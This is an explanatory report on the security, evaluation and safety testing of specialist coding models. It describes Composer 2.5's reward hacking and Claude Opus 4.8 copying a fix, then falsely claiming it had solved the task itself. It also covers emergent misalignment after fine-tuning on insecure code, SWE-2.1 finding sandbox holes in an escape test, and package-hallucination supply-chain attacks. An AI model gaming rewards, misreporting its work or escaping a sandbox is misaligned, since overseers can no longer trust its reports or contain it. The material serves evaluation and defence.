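Specialist coding models have shown no clear advantage in security. In BaxBench, attacks succeeded on around half of the working programs from each model, including the specialists Codestral and Qwen2.5 Coder. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) compared seven older tools, among them the general models Claude 3 and GPT-4o and the coding tools Phind-70B and Amazon CodeWhisperer. At least 73% of the code from each tool was vulnerable. This figure is higher than BaxBench's partly because the study used a code scanner and GPT-4o's judgement, which may flag flaws that nobody could exploit.

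The best recent comparison is Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which extends SusVibes to 200 tasks. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that the agents are insecure without them. It tested Composer 2.5 and eight other models in Cursor's harness between February and May 2026. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model in Cursor | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
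|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.9% | 18.4% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.3% | 17.9% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 15.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.3 | 48.0% | 14.5% | 30% |
| Composer 2.5 | 75.4% | 14.0% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.9% | 5.6% | 20% |

Composer 2.5 produced as many working solutions as Claude Opus 4.8 but fewer secure ones, even though it ran in the harness Cursor had trained it in. The gap is at most 13 tasks, and each model attempted each task only once. Claude Opus 4.6, a general model, did worse than Composer. The table omits Kimi K2.5, Composer's base model, so it can't show whether Cursor's training made the code more or less secure.

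These scores exclude solutions that the model seems to have remembered from the project's real fix. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that some models reproduced long comments from the original fix word for word. Excluding these solutions and changing the scoring lowered Composer 2.5's secure share from 16.3% to 14.0%. A remembered fix would still protect a user, but it doesn't show that the model can avoid a flaw in a new program.

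The strongest general models have since improved a great deal. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 produced working solutions to 87.2% of the tasks and secure solutions to 36.9%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 82.1% and 34.1%. Almost three in five of each model's working solutions were still insecure.

Part of this progress comes from solving more tasks. In Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026), the secure share rose from 19.6% with Fable 5 to 37.4% with Fable 5.1, slightly above the figure he published later. The share of working solutions also rose, from 60.3% to 87.2%. If the proportion of working solutions that were secure had stayed the same, the secure share would still have risen to about 28%. So roughly half of the improvement came from better programming in general, and the rest from writing safer code.

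A newer model isn't always safer, though. From Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, the secure share rose by 2.3 points in Cursor's harness but fell by 2.3 points in Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) studied 32 models from seven families and advise developers to repeat their security checks after every change of model. They also found that compact models usually write less secure code than the largest model in the same family. This matters for small specialist models, whose main advantages are speed and price, although the study compared models by size and did not compare specialists with general models.

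Restricting the output to code doesn't prevent security flaws either, because an insecure program is still valid code. A mask that enforces type rules would accept the faulty password function in Django because the function's types are all correct.

### Packages that don't exist

Programmers often install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries where almost anyone can publish. Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, and usually the installation fails. But *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how an attacker could collect the names that popular models invent most often and register them in advance. Anyone who then installed one of these packages on a model's advice would be installing the attacker's code. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on.

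The attack relies on models inventing the same names repeatedly, since nobody can register every possible name. It doesn't require access to the model or to the victim's computer. The attack may also spread to everyone who uses the victim's project.

*We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen and colleagues, was one of the first large studies of invented packages. They used around 40,000 programming questions to collect over a million package recommendations from 16 models. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that this study and another early one found that the rate of invented packages depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

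*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, under ordinary prompting, an average of 24.7% of the Python packages recommended by eight models didn't exist. Qwen-1.5b, one of the smallest, recommended 100,896 packages, 48% of which didn't exist. Some of these models are far smaller than those behind leading coding agents, so the average may not apply to agents such as Composer.

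Python comes with many built-in modules that don't appear in its package registry, and counting them as invented would have raised the average to 32.3%. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers treated built-in modules the same way.

Specialized coding models invent packages too. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested coding models on Go, a language in which a package's name is usually a web address. More than half of the GitHub addresses the models gave didn't exist. The models often gave a real site but got the rest of the address wrong.

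Looking up relevant information and adding it to the prompt cut the Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. But three of the seven alternatives to ordinary prompting made the problem worse, and one raised the rate to 32.3%.

A filter that checks only grammar can't catch an invented package, because a line that imports one is valid code. PackMonitor is designed to eliminate invented names by monitoring the model while it writes. In principle, a mask could do this by allowing only names from a list of existing packages. But an attacker can register an invented name and so make the package exist, so the list protects users only if someone has also checked that its packages are trustworthy.

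### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow coding task can also change how it behaves outside coding. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts an experiment from the same year in which Betley and colleagues took models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them on examples of an assistant answering with insecure code. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

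The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialized for coding.

The researchers also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code presented as educational material. Neither set produced the effect. The secure code results show that extra coding practice isn't enough to cause it. The educational examples show that exposure to flawed code isn't enough either, and that the context in which the model learns to write the flaws matters.

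One possible explanation is that the model learns something more general than the coding mistake. If an assistant repeatedly gives people dangerous code without a good reason, the simplest pattern behind its answers may be that it doesn't care about their interests. That pattern would also affect its answers to questions about health or money. In the educational examples, the request calls for the flaws, so the same code doesn't suggest a careless or hostile assistant.

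*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. This could happen together with the first process. But erosion that any fine-tuning would cause can't explain the results, because training on secure code would then have caused the same harm.

Specialist coding models don't necessarily become misaligned in this way. Their training data contains many flaws but also a large amount of sound code, whereas the experiment used a dataset of insecure answers. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.3-Codex behaved much like the general GPT-5.2 in conversational safety tests, which is mildly reassuring. The danger is greater for a company that fine-tunes a model on a small set of its own programs without checking them for flaws. If the company then tested only the model's coding, it would miss any change in the model's other answers.

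A code-only filter could hide the toxic prose from users, but the model behind it would be just as misaligned and could still write harmful programs. The experiment is weaker evidence about models trained only on code, because it started with models that had already learned from broad data and been through safety training.

### When the score rewards a shortcut

Reinforcement learning can produce unwanted behaviour even if nobody puts a bad example in the data. The model learns whatever raises its score, including reward hacking, where it passes a test without doing the intended work.

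*Introducing Composer 2.5* gives two examples from the training of Cursor's model. To create many difficult training tasks, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working codebase, then asked the model to write it again. The model earned the reward if the feature's original tests passed. In one task, the model found a temporary file left behind by a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the deleted function's signature, the line that gives its name and inputs. In another, it found compiled Java code and converted it back into readable form to reconstruct the interface of an outside library.

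A resourceful programmer might do the same after losing a file, and neither trick would necessarily harm a user. But Cursor wanted to teach the model to design and write features, and the reward also encouraged it to search for leftovers. A reward that penalises effort can make this worse. Cognition used the formula *R* = *S* − *λC* for SWE-2. With *λ* set to 0.1 and *S* = 1 for both solutions, if writing a feature has a *C* of 4 and recovering it has a *C* of 1, the honest solution earns 0.6 and the shortcut earns 0.9.

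The same formula can favour insecure code. If the tests check only whether a program works, a secure and an insecure solution both get *S* = 1, and the secure one receives a lower reward if it takes longer to write. The difference would be small, since Vero and colleagues found that secure programs were only 5.9% longer on average, but nothing in such a reward would favour secure code. This may help explain why Gemini 3 Pro solved far more SusVibes tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro without a matching improvement in security. On the tasks that all four models in that study could solve, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

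Cursor noticed the two shortcuts with monitoring tools that use AI agents to examine training attempts. The score alone wouldn't have revealed them. In a separate post on training with real users, Cursor says a model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when the model hasn't done what they wanted. User complaints are a useful check on many shortcuts but a poor one on security, because users may be satisfied with an insecure program until someone attacks it.

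Federico Cassano said in an interview with Sequoia Capital that models behave differently when they recognise that an environment is simulated, and try tricks to get a better reward. A model's behaviour in training tasks, good or bad, may therefore not carry over to real work.

General models take similar shortcuts. In one of Endor Labs' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was told not to recover an existing fix, but it found an installed copy of the finished software in its working folder and read the missing function from it. It wrote that the copy confirmed a solution it had already worked out, although the record of its work contained no earlier draft. It then copied the function into the project character for character. The false account is more worrying than the copying, because anyone who relied on it would have believed that the model had solved the problem itself.

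An agent may also escape the environment it runs in. Developers usually run coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep mistakes from affecting other systems. While training SWE-2.1, Cognition ran a test in which the model tried to escape, and an automatic alert went out if it succeeded. The model found new vulnerabilities four times, even though Cognition had already searched the sandbox extensively for weaknesses. Each time, the alert reached researchers, who responded immediately.

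These incidents show that a company can overlook holes in a sandbox that its own model can find. They aren't evidence that SWE-2.1 wanted to get out or would try without being asked, because the test called for an escape. But the ability to find such holes could matter if a model discovered that leaving the sandbox was the easiest way to earn a reward. A sandbox that was secure enough for an earlier model may therefore not be secure enough for its successor.

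### Code runs before anyone reads it

A faulty program can delete a database or expose customers' passwords without anyone having read it, whereas a wrong sentence usually does harm only after someone has read it and acted on it. Coding agents leave even less time to notice a mistake because they run commands while they work. If an agent invents a package name that an attacker has registered, it may install the package in the same session, before the user knows the project uses it.

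Many people now practice "vibe coding", in which they describe what they want in ordinary language and deliberately review little of the code the model writes. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 reader survey by *The Information* in which 75% of respondents said they worked this way, and 90% of those found it satisfactory. These readers aren't representative of programmers in general. Their satisfaction is easy to understand, because users can see whether a feature works but usually can't see whether it is secure.

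Reading the code is also expensive. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions in Endor Labs' benchmark for about $10 each, 47% less than Claude Opus 5. But human reviewers would have to read every solution from that run to tell which were secure, at a cost of about $7,800. Compagna puts the cost of generating the solutions at $672, so reviewing them would cost more than eleven times as much.

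Endor Labs has a commercial interest in companies buying tools that reduce this work, and its estimate depends on how long a review takes and what the reviewer earns. Still, the comparison shows a weakness in the main commercial argument for specialist coding models, because a model like Composer 2.5 lowers the cost of writing code but not of checking it. If a company uses the savings to generate more code without paying for more review, more code will run without anyone having read it.

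## How should coding ability be measured?

Human review is slow and expensive, so most coding benchmarks run a model's program and use software to check whether it works. This makes it possible to score thousands of attempts, but the scores are only as reliable as the tasks and tests. In 2026, auditors found serious faults in two of the best-known benchmarks. Comparing a coding specialist with a general model also involves choices that can't be seen in a single percentage, such as which harness each model ran in.

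### Running the program

Researchers used to score a model's code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. This works badly because programs that look different can do the same thing, and changing one symbol can change what a program does. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that wrong programs from OpenAI's Codex often matched the reference text better than correct ones did. Instead, they ran the programs against unit tests, which call a function with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, which contained solutions to many published problems.

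A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore reported pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes every test. To estimate it, a tester collects *n* attempts at a problem, counts the *c* correct ones, and calculates:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

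Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 3 are correct. For *k* = 1, 7 of the 10 possible choices are failures, so pass@1 is 30%. For *k* = 5, 21 of the 252 possible choices contain only failures, so pass@5 is 92%. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 gives only 83% because it allows the same failed attempt to be chosen more than once.

The 92% applies only if someone can tell which of the five programs is correct. Chen and colleagues compare this to having an oracle that knows the tests. With 100 attempts per problem, a version of Codex produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of problems. When the researchers selected one program without the tests, using the model's highest average probability, it was correct for 44.5% of problems. A single attempt was correct for 37.7%, so this selection method achieved only about a sixth of the possible gain.

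Pass@1 also doesn't show how consistently a model solves each problem. A model that scores 30% might solve the same 30% of problems on every attempt and never solve the rest, or it might solve every problem in three out of ten attempts. With ten attempts per problem, pass@5 would be 30% for the first model and 92% for the second. The first might still be easier to work with, because users could learn which tasks to give it.

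Sampling settings also affect scores. Temperature controls how much a model varies its answers, and for one mid-sized Codex model the best setting was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Testing two models at the same temperature can therefore favour one of them.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on real software repairs instead of short exercises. Each task comes from a fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The model is given the report and the old code, but not the tests. Its change must pass tests that failed before the human fix, without breaking tests that already passed. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

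OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers looked at each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
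- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't request. One description covered a single fault, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, were therefore faulty. OpenAI called them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a score of 97% for Claude Opus 5 as of September 2026. If that run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed 15 and so passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. It could have guessed some of the hidden requirements, but it may also have remembered them.

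OpenAI found direct evidence that models had memorized some of the benchmark's tasks. It used GPT-5 to probe three other models for details of each task over 15 turns, while a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of its description and the exact fix, with line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

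In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers identified 249 (34.1%).

Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. Human reviewers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. If every broken task were impossible instead, no model could have scored much above 70%. Because faults can raise or lower a score, adding a fixed amount can't correct for them. They also make small differences hard to interpret, such as the two-point gap between OpenAI's general and specialist models on this benchmark.

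Models are less likely to have memorised solutions to tasks drawn from private code. Scale Labs reports that GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro and 14.9% on a private part, while Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. The private projects may be harder, so memorisation can't be assumed to explain the drops. Either way, a public score can be a poor guide to how well a model will do on a company's own code.

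### Tasks from private work

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* makes four criticisms of public benchmarks. First, the tasks differ from everyday programming, since SWE-bench consists mostly of isolated bug fixes and Terminal-Bench includes puzzles such as finding a chess move. Second, the prompts give too much detail and assume a narrow set of right answers. Third, models may have trained on the solutions. Fourth, most benchmarks check only whether code works, although programmers also care about its readability and cost, and about how the agent behaves while writing it.

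Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes a tool that traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it, which gives Cursor a real request and a solution that an engineer accepted. The requests (median 390 characters) are much shorter than those in public benchmarks, but the solutions (median 181 changed lines) are much longer. Since a short request can have many good solutions, Cursor uses AI agents as graders. It replaces tasks every few months and checks the rankings against how customers respond to the models in its product.

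This answers the complaints fairly well, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks or the graders, and the method of collecting tasks may leave out jobs that agents failed and engineers finished by hand. The technical report claims that CursorBench completely avoids contamination from training data, whereas Jain says only that private code reduces the risk. Jain's claim is easier to accept, especially for Composer, whose developers own much of the code in the test.

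Composer also has an advantage because it was trained for this kind of work. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent benchmarks but came out ahead on CursorBench when all the models used Cursor's default settings.

Scores from different versions of CursorBench aren't comparable. The same model, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on version 3.1 and 27.7% on version 4.0, which added long tasks that test, among other things, whether the model understands the user's intent. Terminal-Bench now addresses this problem by changing the first digit of its version number whenever a revision requires models to be retested.

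The Real-SWE benchmark uses private code that real businesses depend on, licensed from companies that don't make AI models. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) reports tests of eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks. In one task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. The agent has to work out that some businesses set their own rate, others look it up by the buyer's address, and others collect none, and that certain customers are always exempt. It also has to file each completed sale with the right tax service.

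Each combination attempted each task eight times, for a total of 640 runs. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI with 33.8%, a gap of four runs out of 80. Repeating a task shows how reliably a model solves it, but with only ten tasks, a different choice of tasks could easily change the order. All eight models are general-purpose, so Real-SWE doesn't yet show how a specialist coding model would do.

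### Would a maintainer accept it?

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, may reject code that passes its tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes. The study covers 95 tasks from three SWE-bench Verified projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

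They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests, and the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed those tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the reported fault.

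The models date from 2024 and 2025, and unlike human contributors, they had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The study is still a good reason not to rank models by tests alone, because the gap differs between models. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

Differences in method can explain why METR and OpenAI appear to disagree about the tests. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they found valid work on only one task. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely. METR also judged whole changes, and a change that fails an unfair test can still be wrong for another reason.

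Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark is designed to reflect maintainers' judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a change, and non-blockers, such as style. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it loses the weight of the non-blockers it misses, so a change that misses 30% of the total weight scores 70%.

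Ordinary tests check some requirements. For others, software limits which files a change may touch, or a language model judges the style. If the agent writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the original faulty code, where they should fail because the fault is still there. When a good solution uses different names from the reference solution, another language model adapts the tests. Maintainers also check the grading by trying to get deliberately bad solutions past it, and by writing unusual but valid ones to see whether it is too strict.

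One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the change failed a blocker because if someone later made the function send its text elsewhere, only the first line would go there. Careful reviewers might disagree about whether to accept this change. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human solutions that had already been accepted once.

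In version 2.0, Cognition put more weight on unstated requirements, which it calls "thoroughness". Tasks also have 43% more blockers, which alone can lower scores a lot. If a model meets each blocker 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them 59% of the time when there are five and 48% of the time when there are seven. A lower score on the new version therefore doesn't necessarily mean the programming itself is much harder.

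Cognition says FrontierCode makes far fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes this claim hard to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

### What a fair comparison requires

The choice of harness can determine whether a specialist appears to have improved on its base model. Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 in its own harness and also listed the scores Moonshot AI had reported for the model.

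| Benchmark | Composer 2, Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 65.1% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 61.7% | 47.3% | 50.8% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than its base model in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the figure Moonshot reported. Much of the larger gain may come from familiarity with Cursor's tools rather than better programming. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is at least 10.9 points by either comparison, which is better evidence that the training improved the model.

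Testers can reasonably give every model the same harness or let each model use its best one. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety gave every model the same simple harness, with only a command line. Specific Labs mostly used each developer's own. A shared harness suits a comparison of models, provided that neither model trained in it, while using each model's best harness suits a customer choosing between products. Testing a specialist in its own harness and its rival in an unfamiliar one serves neither purpose. Testers also have to report other settings, since Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores rose significantly after an upgrade to the harness, test environments and token limits.

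Every score should be reported with its effort level and cost. FrontierCode's main results show each model at its best effort level, which shows what the model can do but may compare a cheap run with a very expensive one. CursorBench lists each effort level separately with its average cost, so customers can compare models at the same price. Testers should also count refusals separately. In Cursor's Terminal-Bench tests, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of GPT-5.4's tasks, and Cursor scored them as zero. Blocked tasks matter to customers, but they aren't evidence that GPT-5.4 couldn't do the work.

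The tasks should come from someone who develops neither model, and there should be enough of them to tell the models' scores apart. If a model makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks and solves about half, its score has a standard error of 5 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 points if the results are independent. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces this error, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both, but a lead of two or three points would still be weak evidence that one model is better.

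To learn whether specialisation helped, a tester also needs to run the base model as a control, in the same harness and with the same budget. Otherwise, the tester may credit specialisation for skills the model inherited from its base.

Some coding tasks should require knowledge beyond programming, such as the tax rules in Real-SWE's billing task. A benchmark that covers only the work a code-only model was trained for can't show where the model's ability starts to decline.

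### Understanding a vague request

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a CursorBench task that consists of a stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) followed by the single word "fix". The agent has to decide whether the user wants to stop the crash, repair the underlying fault, or both. Making that decision is partly a language skill, and a coding specialist could lose some of it during training and still score well on benchmarks whose tasks are fully specified.

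Many benchmarks give the model almost complete instructions. Cognition quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which the model must make a software library faster. The instructions list what to leave out, what the hidden tests will check and how large the speed-up must be. A model can do well on such a task without having to infer what the user wants.

A better test would give each model the same tasks twice, once with a full description and once with the short message a busy programmer would send. Suppose a specialist and a general model both solve 60% of the tasks with full descriptions, but with short messages the specialist solves 35% and the general model 50%. It would take both scores to show that the models are equally good at programming from a specification but the specialist is worse at working out what the user wants.

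Cursor already tests some of these skills separately. In one set of tasks the prompts are ambiguous, in another the agent should answer questions without editing code, and in a third it receives new instructions halfway through. Systems restricted to code need an additional check because, for example, a model that can output only SQL can't ask what the user meant. Its test should include questions that no single query can answer, to see whether it returns a confident but misleading result.

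A general model's average across subjects is no substitute for these tests. If coding is one of ten equally weighted subjects, a 20-point gain in coding raises the average by only 2 points, the same as a 20-point gain in history. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex and the general GPT-5.2 were level on professional work but far apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Exam questions in law or physics also tend to state the problem completely, so even a very high average may be a poor guide to how a model will respond to a stack trace and the word "fix".

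## Which safety tests does a code-only model need, and which does the law require?

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI identified the dangers Codex might pose before testing for them. It used hazard analysis, a technique engineers apply to systems whose failure can kill people. OpenAI now tests its specialist coding models for biological as well as cyber risks, while Cursor and Cognition have published much less about safety testing. European law requires safety tests mainly for models trained with a very large amount of computing power, so it can leave out a dangerous specialist model.

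### Rating the hazards of Codex

Khlaaf and colleagues began with four kinds of harm. A model could contribute directly to injury or damage, drive people to harm themselves or others, discriminate against a group, or cause mistakes with serious consequences. The last kind includes false information used in a medical decision, but not a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating. None of the four is specific to code, so the list also applies to general-purpose models.

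They then rated how severe each hazard would be and how likely it was. The two ratings together determine what the developer should do.

| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
| Critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
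| Major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
| Minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must stop and fix it at once. If it is undesirable, senior managers must decide whether to accept it.

One hazard was that a hostile group could use Codex to help build a weapons system. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could write only short programs from tight specifications, so the risk was acceptable after review. A more ordinary hazard was that Codex would continue buggy code with more bugs. They rated this critical and probable, which made the risk unacceptable. They judged that security scanners, training to block bad suggestions and clearer documentation would lower the likelihood to occasional,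 but the risk would still be undesirable.

The weapons rating depended on what Codex couldn't do. If a later model raised the hazard's likelihood to "occasional", the risk would become unacceptable, even though the harm would be no worse. A developer therefore has to repeat the analysis whenever a model's ability changes.

To estimate likelihood, Khlaaf and colleagues needed to know how well Codex could program. They judged this by the complexity of the specifications it could satisfy, because existing measures applied only to the finished code. Counting a program's branches, for example, helps predict how many bugs it has but is a poor measure of the skill needed to write it.

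Some specifications are hard because they are abstract. "Let customers return what they bought" states an intention, so a programmer has to work out the rules, the database changes and the screens, whereas "Return true if the order is less than 30 days old" leaves almost nothing to work out. Other specifications are hard because of what the program has to keep track of.

| What the specification requires | How Codex did |
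|---|---|
| Tracking variables that depend on each other | Encouraging with two or three, poor with four or more |
| Rules over time, such as never dividing by zero | Fairly good when the task was short, poor when it was complex and unusual |
| Several processes running at once | Failed at every level |
| Random or unpredictable behaviour | Good at random numbers, useful for standard machine learning code |
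| Design across several modules | Struggled |
| Limits on what secret information can leak | Beyond its ability |

The last row covers rules such as noninterference, which requires that people without access see the same output whatever the secret data is. The Django password function in SusVibes broke such a rule because its response time revealed which accounts existed. Ordinary tests check one output at a time, so they can easily miss this kind of leak.

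The method needs an expert to interpret the model's output, and the results can be fragile. Changing a single word in the request often determined whether Codex wrote a correct program. Khlaaf and colleagues also had too little data to calculate probabilities, so they rated likelihood by judgement.

The framework's main gap is coding agents, which it predates. It treats Codex as a source of suggestions that a person accepts or rejects, and one risk it covers is that people will trust those suggestions too readily. The hazards the paper singles out don't include an agent deleting a user's files, following instructions hidden in a web page or breaking out of its sandbox. Testing single answers would also underestimate an agent's abilities, because an agent can correct its own mistakes.

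Khlaaf and colleagues did anticipate two other current concerns. They listed as hazards the faster development of neural networks and the use of a coding model for work unrelated to code.

### Which tests can a developer drop?

A developer can reasonably drop a safety test if the model has no way to cause the harm that the test covers. The evidence needed to prove this depends on whether the developer has narrowed the model's data, its training or its output.

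| Risk | Usual test of a general model | Code-trained model | Coding specialist | Code-restricted system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Exploiting flaws, attacking simulated networks | Full test | Full test, in its own harness | Full test, unless it allows only read-only queries |
| Biological and chemical | Expert questions, troubleshooting laboratory work | Short knowledge test, then the full test if it beats chance | Full test, unless the base tested safe | Test of the model behind the filter, plus attempts to get text through |
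| Persuasion | Trials of whether its messages change people's minds | Short writing test, then trials if it can argue coherently | Same trials as the base | Trials using comments, messages and program output |
| Insecure output | Security tests of its code, if it writes any | Attacks on working programs, checks for invented packages | Same, compared with the base | Same for general programs; permission checks for queries |
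| Misaligned action | Deception, sabotage and agent tasks | Agent tasks | Agent tasks and general questions | Agent tasks, with the filter on and off |
| Automation of AI research | Research engineering tasks | Full test | Full test | Full test, unless it can't write general programs |

A model that can write any program needs tests for cyber attacks, insecure output, misaligned actions by agents and the automation of AI research, however little else it knows, because these risks all depend heavily on programming. In one of OpenAI's tests of AI research, for example, the model has to reproduce changes that programmers made to a large internal codebase. In another, it has to diagnose 20 real problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. A coding specialist may do better on such tasks than the general model it came from.

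The case for dropping tests is strongest for a system that can output only read-only queries in a small language. A developer can show from the grammar and the database permissions that the system can't write an exploit or delete a record. This proof doesn't depend on the underlying model's abilities, so it still holds for a later, more capable model as long as the grammar, permissions and data stay the same.

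A code-trained model is least likely to need the tests for biology and persuasion. Before skipping either test, the developer should search the training data for the subject, because code datasets may include scientific software. The developer should then confirm that the model scores no better than chance on a thorough knowledge test. If outsiders will be able to train the model further, the developer should also check how quickly it can learn the subject.

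Evaluators should assume that a coding specialist has its base model's abilities until tests show otherwise. OpenAI's biology results support this, because training for code evidently left the models' knowledge of biology in place. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the coding specialist GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than any other model OpenAI compared. All the models beat the median expert, who scored 22.1%. On a separate set of questions about errors in laboratory procedures, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as the general GPT-5.2 Thinking.

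The specialist's developer may not need to repeat every test. If the base model scored well below the level of concern in biology, and the later training contained only code, a short check could be enough. But if the base model was dangerous, the developer needs the full test to claim that the specialist isn't. If nobody tested the base model, someone has to test the specialist. Cognition trained SWE-2.1 on tasks that included science, so results for the base model, Kimi K3, might underestimate SWE-2.1's abilities.

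### Testing a claim of narrowness

The simplest way to test a company's claim that its model can only code is to ask the model for other work, such as a poem, a medical explanation or a persuasive letter. Testers should put each request in several forms, because a model trained as a coding agent may answer a plain question badly but write the same material as a code comment, a data file or the text of a web page. They should also include examples of good answers in the prompt and allow the model many attempts.

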